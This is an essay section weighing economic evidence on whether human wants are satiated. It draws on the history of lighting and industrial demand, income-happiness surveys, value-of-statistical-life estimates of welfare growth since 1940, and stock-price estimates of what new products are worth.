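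## Evidence on whether human wants are satiated

Records of past discoveries can't show whether much better ones remain, but other evidence bears on how much people would gain from them. If people in rich countries already had nearly everything they could want, even a very good discovery would add little to their lives. Researchers have looked for signs of this in what people buy, how they say they feel, what they will pay to stay alive, and how much they gain from new products.

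### Two centuries of cheaper light

The longest records for a single need are for light. In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality*, Nordhaus (1994) chose artificial light because illumination is the same whether it comes from a candle or an electric lamp, whereas most other goods have changed too much since 1800 to compare their prices directly. He estimated the efficiency of each lighting technology back to Babylonian times and used this to track the price of the light itself. He found that traditional price indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light since the early 1800s by a factor of between 900 and 1,600, or roughly 3.6% to 4% a year over about 190 years.

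People in Britain used far more light as it got cheaper. Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, estimated that between 1800 and 2000 the real price of light there fell 3,000-fold and total consumption rose 40,000-fold. The population grew roughly sixfold, so the average person came to use several thousand times as much. For scale, a wax candle gives about 13 lumens (the standard unit for the light a source emits) and an ordinary sixty-watt bulb about 700, so one bulb gives as much light as about 54 candles.

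Fouquet and Pearson also give figures for the nineteenth century alone, which roughly determine the figures for the twentieth.

| Period | Price of light fell by a factor of | Consumption rose by a factor of | Total spending on light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1900 | over 30 | 500 | rose about 15-fold |
| 1900–2000 | up to 100 | 80 | stayed roughly the same |

In the nineteenth century, people reacted to cheaper light and higher incomes by spending far more on light. In the twentieth, their use of light grew eightyfold while their spending on it stayed about the same. The country became several times richer over the same period, so light took up a shrinking share of what people earned.

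Economists measure how consumption responds to price or income by an elasticity, the percentage change in consumption that goes with a 1% change in either. Fouquet and Pearson estimate that the elasticities for light peaked between the 1840s and the 1890s, at 1.7% more consumption for a 1% fall in price and 3.5% more for a 1% rise in income. Both responses weakened rapidly in the twentieth century, but consumption kept rising. Fouquet and Pearson thought that even in the early twenty-first century people might use noticeably more light if it became cheaper still. Fouquet (2016), in *Lessons from energy history for climate policy*, describes a similar pattern for other energy services, such as heating and transport, in which people respond most strongly to higher income in the middle stages of economic development.

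Comparisons between rich and poor households fit this too. If lamps become 10% more efficient, people who use no more light than before will save about 10% of the energy. If they use more light, they lose part of the saving, and economists call the lost part the rebound. One review that Fouquet and Pearson cite put the rebound at 5–20% for household lighting. For poor households in rural India in the 1990s, another researcher estimated 50–200%. A rebound above 100% means that people use so much more light that they use more energy than before.

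Some of the British figures are rough. For most decades Fouquet and Pearson had no direct record of how much gas or electricity people used for lighting, so they estimated the share from numbers and descriptions. They also extrapolated early national gas consumption from London's. Part of the nineteenth-century boom in lighting use came from people who previously couldn't afford better light. Many households couldn't pay for gas pipes until companies introduced coin meters in the 1890s, and poorer people had to wait for kerosene in the 1860s.

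Human eyes must set some limit on how much light is useful, but people may still be well below it. A typical office is less than a twentieth as bright as full daylight.

### Cloth, steel and cars

Bessen, in *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run*, assembled up to two hundred years of data on the American cotton textile, steel and car industries to explain why employment in each grew for decades and then shrank, although machines were reducing the labour needed per unit of output throughout. According to VoxEU's *Automation and jobs*, productivity in textiles and steel grew at similar rates in the nineteenth century, when employment was rising, and in the late twentieth, when it was falling. The speed of automation therefore doesn't explain the reversal, and Bessen concluded that demand had changed.

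Suppose a new loom lets each weaver make twice as much cloth, and the price halves. If customers buy three times as much cloth, the industry needs 50% more weavers. If they buy only 20% more, it needs 40% fewer. A villager who owns one shirt may buy a second when cloth gets cheaper, and later sheets and curtains. Once she has all of these, she may buy little more when the price falls again.

In *Automation and Jobs* (2019), Bessen describes the later demand as "satiated". But employment can fall just because consumption grows more slowly than productivity. If customers buy 20% more cloth while productivity rises by more than 20%, fewer workers are needed, yet demand is satiated only in a loose sense because customers still wanted more cloth. Employment figures can't show whether consumption slowed or stopped growing, and jobs might also disappear because of imports, without any change in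 what people want. Bessen therefore also used more direct evidence, consumption per head, which grew faster than productivity in the early decades and later flattened.

Even if Americans stopped buying more steel, they might still want more of what steel does for them. They could get it from better alloys, or from aluminium and plastic. Similarly, someone who has a car may have no use for a second one but still want a safer or quieter one, and a count of cars would miss this.

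Demand also took a long time to level off. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen notes that all three industries have had more decades of growing employment than of shrinking employment. In his essay on robots and GDP, Trammell draws on Bessen's work and points out that people spent a growing share of their income on several important kinds of goods as these became more abundant, then a shrinking share once they had nearly enough and had moved on to newer things. He tentatively guesses that this helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady. But sales of old goods can't show how much the newer ones add to people's lives, so some researchers have asked people how they feel.

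### Income and happiness

The best-known evidence that people can have enough money comes from Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton's *High Income Improves Evaluation of Life but Not Emotional Well-Being* (2010). They analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of Americans. Respondents rated their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10 and said whether they had felt emotions such as happiness, worry and sadness the day before. Life ratings kept rising with income, but the emotional answers stopped improving at a household income of about $75,000 a year.

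In *Experienced Well-Being Rises with Income, Even Above $75,000 per Year* (2021), Matthew Killingsworth instead found no plateau in well-being as income rose. A phone app asked 33,391 employed American adults at random moments how they felt right then, on a continuous scale from very bad to very good, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. A given percentage increase in income went with about the same improvement in feeling above $80,000 as below it.

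Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together to find out why they disagreed, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee. In *Income and Emotional Well-Being: A Conflict Resolved* (2023), they concluded that the yes-or-no questions had detected unhappiness better than happiness. Most people said they had been happy the day before, so a fairly happy person and an extremely happy one gave the same answer.

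A reanalysis of Killingsworth's data found that happiness plateaued only among the least happy 15–20% of people at each income. Their happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off, perhaps because money does little for bereavement or depression. For people in the middle of the range, happiness kept rising at the same rate. Among the happiest 30%, it rose faster above $100,000.

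The overall effect is small. Median happiness was about five points higher on a 100-point scale at a household income of $250,000 than at $15,000. That is about four doublings of income, or 1.25 points per doubling. At that rate, going from $240,000 to $480,000 adds as much happiness as going from $15,000 to $30,000, so each extra dollar adds a sixteenth as much for the richer household.

But this isn't satiation, because a satiated household would gain nothing from its next doubling of income, and these households gained as much from each doubling as from the one before. If that pattern held at every income, more money would always help, and the only ceiling would be the top of the survey's scale. At this rate, someone who scored 65 on an income of $240,000 would need 28 more doublings to reach the top score of 100. Their income would then be about $64 trillion a year, more than half of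 what the whole world produces.

Very few respondents in these surveys are rich, so a plateau could exist at some much higher income. In *Money and Happiness: Extended Evidence Against Satiation* (2024), Killingsworth compared his respondents with millionaires from earlier surveys. The millionaires rated their life satisfaction between about 5.5 and 6 out of 7, against about 4.6 for people earning around $100,000. The gap between the wealthy and middle-income groups was nearly three times the gap between the middle-income and low-income groups. This comparison is less reliable than the earlier ones because it combines separate surveys, and rich people who agree to answer such questions may not be typical.

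None of these studies shows that money caused the difference, since cheerful people may find it easier to earn more. Rich people may also be happier because they are ahead of others, in which case making everybody richer would not make them happier. The economist Richard Easterlin reported in 1974 that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but the average American hadn't become clearly happier as the country grew richer. Researchers still argue about how general this pattern is and what explains it.

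One possible explanation, unrelated to rank, is that people may rate their lives against the best life they can imagine, which changes as new things become possible. A villager might rate her life 8 out of 10 both before and after someone invents the flute, yet be very unwilling to give up music afterwards. Happiness surveys would then miss much of what new goods add. They are better at comparing people who live at the same time, but those people can all buy from the same range of products. Even a firm plateau would therefore show only that the rich had reached the limit of what known goods can add, which Trammell already thinks is nearly true.

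### What people will pay to stay alive

Trammell and Jones compare different periods using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, scaled up to one whole death. In an example from Faster, Please!, workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more worker in every 10,000. Ten thousand such workers would together receive $10 million for one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million.

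How many dollars someone will pay to stay alive depends on how good they expect the rest of their life to be and on how much they would get out of spending the money instead. Trammell and Jones express this as

VSL = lifetime utility / value of one more dollar,

where lifetime utility is everything a person expects to enjoy from now on, with later years counting somewhat less, and death counts as zero. Suppose the VSL rises from $5 million to $10 million. If an extra dollar is now worth half as much to people, their lives are no better than before. If a dollar is still worth 80% as much, their lives are 60% better.

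We can't observe the value of a dollar directly, but we can infer how it changes from the way people save. Imagine someone who can earn 5% interest and who cares 1% less about enjoyment next year than about enjoyment now. If they expected a dollar to be worth as much next year as this year, they should save more. They should keep moving money into next year until they expect a dollar then to be worth about 4% less than a dollar now. So if people save sensibly, the value of a dollar falls each year by the interest rate minus their impatience, and

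growth of lifetime utility = growth of VSL + impatience − interest rate.

Between 1940 and 2024, the value of a statistical life (VSL) in the United States grew by 6.0% a year, and the interest rate averaged 4.7%. Assuming people discount future utility by 1% a year, lifetime utility grew by 2.3% a year and was 6.9 times as high in 2024 as in 1940.

This method doesn't require a price index. If all prices doubled, people would want twice as many dollars for the same risk, but each dollar would be worth half as much to them, so the two changes would cancel out. Trammell and Jones don't need to work out how many horses are equivalent to a smartphone. The method also counts better medicine, cleaner air and greater freedom, as long as they make people's lives more valuable to them.

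The conventional method converts consumption into quality of life using a function that never changes. For this comparison, Trammell and Jones use the logarithm of consumption divided by $1,000 a year. If someone's consumption rises from $10,000 to $50,000, the result rises from 2.3 to 3.9, a gain of only 70%. By this method, American lives have become about twice as good since 1940. (A logarithm has no upper limit, and Trammell chose it because it flattens more slowly than the functions economists usually assume.) A natural explanation for the gap between twofold and sevenfold is that new and better goods have raised the limit on how much consumption can improve people's lives. If so, Americans in 1940 were much further from the best attainable life than they would have guessed from the goods they knew.

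In a second version of the calculation, Trammell and Jones assume that the VSL rises in proportion to income, and get about a fivefold rise. They presented these results as preliminary in March 2026. In their June working paper, they describe the rise as possibly more than fivefold.

The figures for shorter periods vary a great deal.

| Period | Growth of VSL per year | Interest rate | Growth of lifetime utility per year |
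|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 10.6% | 1.5% | 10.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 3.2% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| 1960–1970 | 11.5% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| 1970–1980 | 9.6% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4% | 4.9% | −0.5% |

Lifetime utility rose almost ninefold in the forty years before 1980 and then fell by about a fifth over the next forty-four. The decline depends on joining two different kinds of estimate, so it may not mean that Americans had run out of things that make life better.

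The figures up to 1980 come from *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940–1980* (Costa and Kahn, 2004), which estimated the VSL for every tenth year and found that it rose by 1.5% to 1.7% for each 1% rise in national income per person. The series Trammell took from this paper covers men aged 18 to 30 with at least some high school education, while the 2024 figure of $13.7 million is the one the US Department of Transportation uses for everyone. Trammell worried that little could be learned from extending the series in this way, because different methods of estimating the VSL give such different answers. If the right figure for 2024 were about $17 million, the fall since 1980 would disappear.

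The choice of interest rate makes an even larger difference. Trammell and Jones start from the rate on Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government, and add one percentage point because investors accept a lower return on bills that are so easy to sell. Each further point lowers the annual growth of lifetime utility by one percentage point, which divides the final result by about 2.3 over 84 years. Their second calculation changes as follows.

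| Interest rate used | Lifetime utility in 2024 compared with 1940 |
|---|---|
| Treasury bill rate | 11.9 times as high |
| 1 point higher (baseline) | 5.1 times |
| 2 points higher | 2.2 times |
| 3 points higher | about the same |
| 4 points higher | 0.4 times |

Trammell and Jones acknowledge in the working paper that the highest of these rates would mean lives had become less than half as good, which is hard to believe of a period that brought antibiotics and much longer lives. But rejecting the higher rates for that reason means using our existing beliefs about progress to choose the calculation that is supposed to measure it. The results also depend on other assumptions. If people can't buy annuities, which pay out for as long as the buyer lives, the estimates rise to between 13 and 17 times the 1940 level. Some ways of allowing for risk make the growth negative.

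The value of a statistical life (VSL) could also have risen because people became more afraid of dying. Trammell suggests they may have stopped believing in heaven, or come to see coal mining as more dangerous. He also considers whether the VSL grew more slowly than Costa and Kahn thought, and whether the value of a dollar kept falling faster than savers expected. He regards the result as slight evidence for each of these explanations, as well as for a large improvement in people's lives. According to Faster, Please!, he and Jones call their calculation "just suggestive", which seems right.

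Hall and Jones modelled the growth of American health spending and found that as other consumption brings smaller gains, people put more of their income into living longer. They project that health will take a third of American spending by the middle of this century. Someone with a full wardrobe and a good car may have little use for more of either, but would still like to live another ten years.

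### What new products are worth

People who had nothing left to want wouldn't pay for anything new. In *New Products*, Mukherjee, Pellegrino and colleagues estimated how much Americans gain from new products, using product announcements by companies listed on American stock exchanges between 2002 and 2021. The change in a company's share price when it announces a product shows how much profit investors expect the product to bring over the years. The researchers then used a model of competition between companies to estimate how much profit rivals lose and how much buyers benefit beyond the price they pay.

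The results differ a lot between versions of the paper. The October 2025 version of *New Products* puts the gains at 0.2–0.4% of American GDP a year, with about 60% going to producers. Another version puts them at 0.9–2.2% of GDP, with about 39% going to producers. The split matters because investors reveal only the profits they expect, so the benefit to buyers has to be estimated with the model. If producers gain $100 million from a product, buyers gain about $67 million in the October version and about $156 million in the other. Diewert and Feenstra had a similar problem with frozen juice, where the estimated gain varied fivefold depending on the assumed demand curve.

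In both versions, a minority of announcements account for most of the gains. One would expect this if the usefulness of new products has a fat upper tail, although the sample includes only products that companies expected to sell.

The method also omits inventions from unlisted companies and public laboratories, and it can't easily value products that people use for free. Researchers on the GDP-B project, which Trammell describes, value free products by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give one up. Neither method distinguishes the first smartphone from a slightly better model, or a novel from a perfume that people buy only because its seller made them ashamed of how they smell.

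Even a perfect estimate in dollars wouldn't show how close people are to having all they want. If the villagers had far more coins than they could use, one of them might pay a thousand for a new song that she enjoyed only slightly more than the old ones, because the coins were worth so little to her. This is why Trammell and Jones have to correct the VSL for the falling value of a dollar. The estimates from stock prices include no such correction.

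### From single needs to wants as a whole

The history of lighting and cloth shows that people can come to have nearly enough of one thing, in the sense that they no longer buy much more of it when its price falls. It doesn't show that they are running out of wants, because they can spend the money they save on other things. The happiness surveys are the best evidence on whether those other things are worth having. At today's incomes they apparently are, but each doubling of income adds only a little happiness. The VSL figures are consistent with much larger gains since 1940 but don't establish them. The stock-market estimates show that people still pay for new products, but not how much those products improve their lives.

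These results also cover only a narrow range of incomes. Ten doublings take an income of $15,000 to about $15 million, more than almost anyone in the surveys earned. Hanson's arithmetic about atoms involved a standard of living 10^140 times subsistence, which is 465 doublings. At 1.25 points per doubling, that would add 581 points to a 100-point scale. At some point, then, the pattern that fits today's households must fail or people must start to mean something different by their answers, and nobody can tell from the existing data where that point is.

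These studies also cover only people with human brains and human lifespans. Someone who lived for ten thousand years might tire of things that nobody today lives long enough to tire of. Someone with an altered mind might enjoy things that no one today could appreciate, or might be permanently content with a full granary. Hanson limited his claim to creatures like us for this reason.

The evidence also covers only goods that people know about. Economists in Trammell's horse-only society couldn't have learned from the demand for horses how much people would want antibiotics, nor can we learn from the figures for steel and light how much people will want goods that nobody has invented yet.
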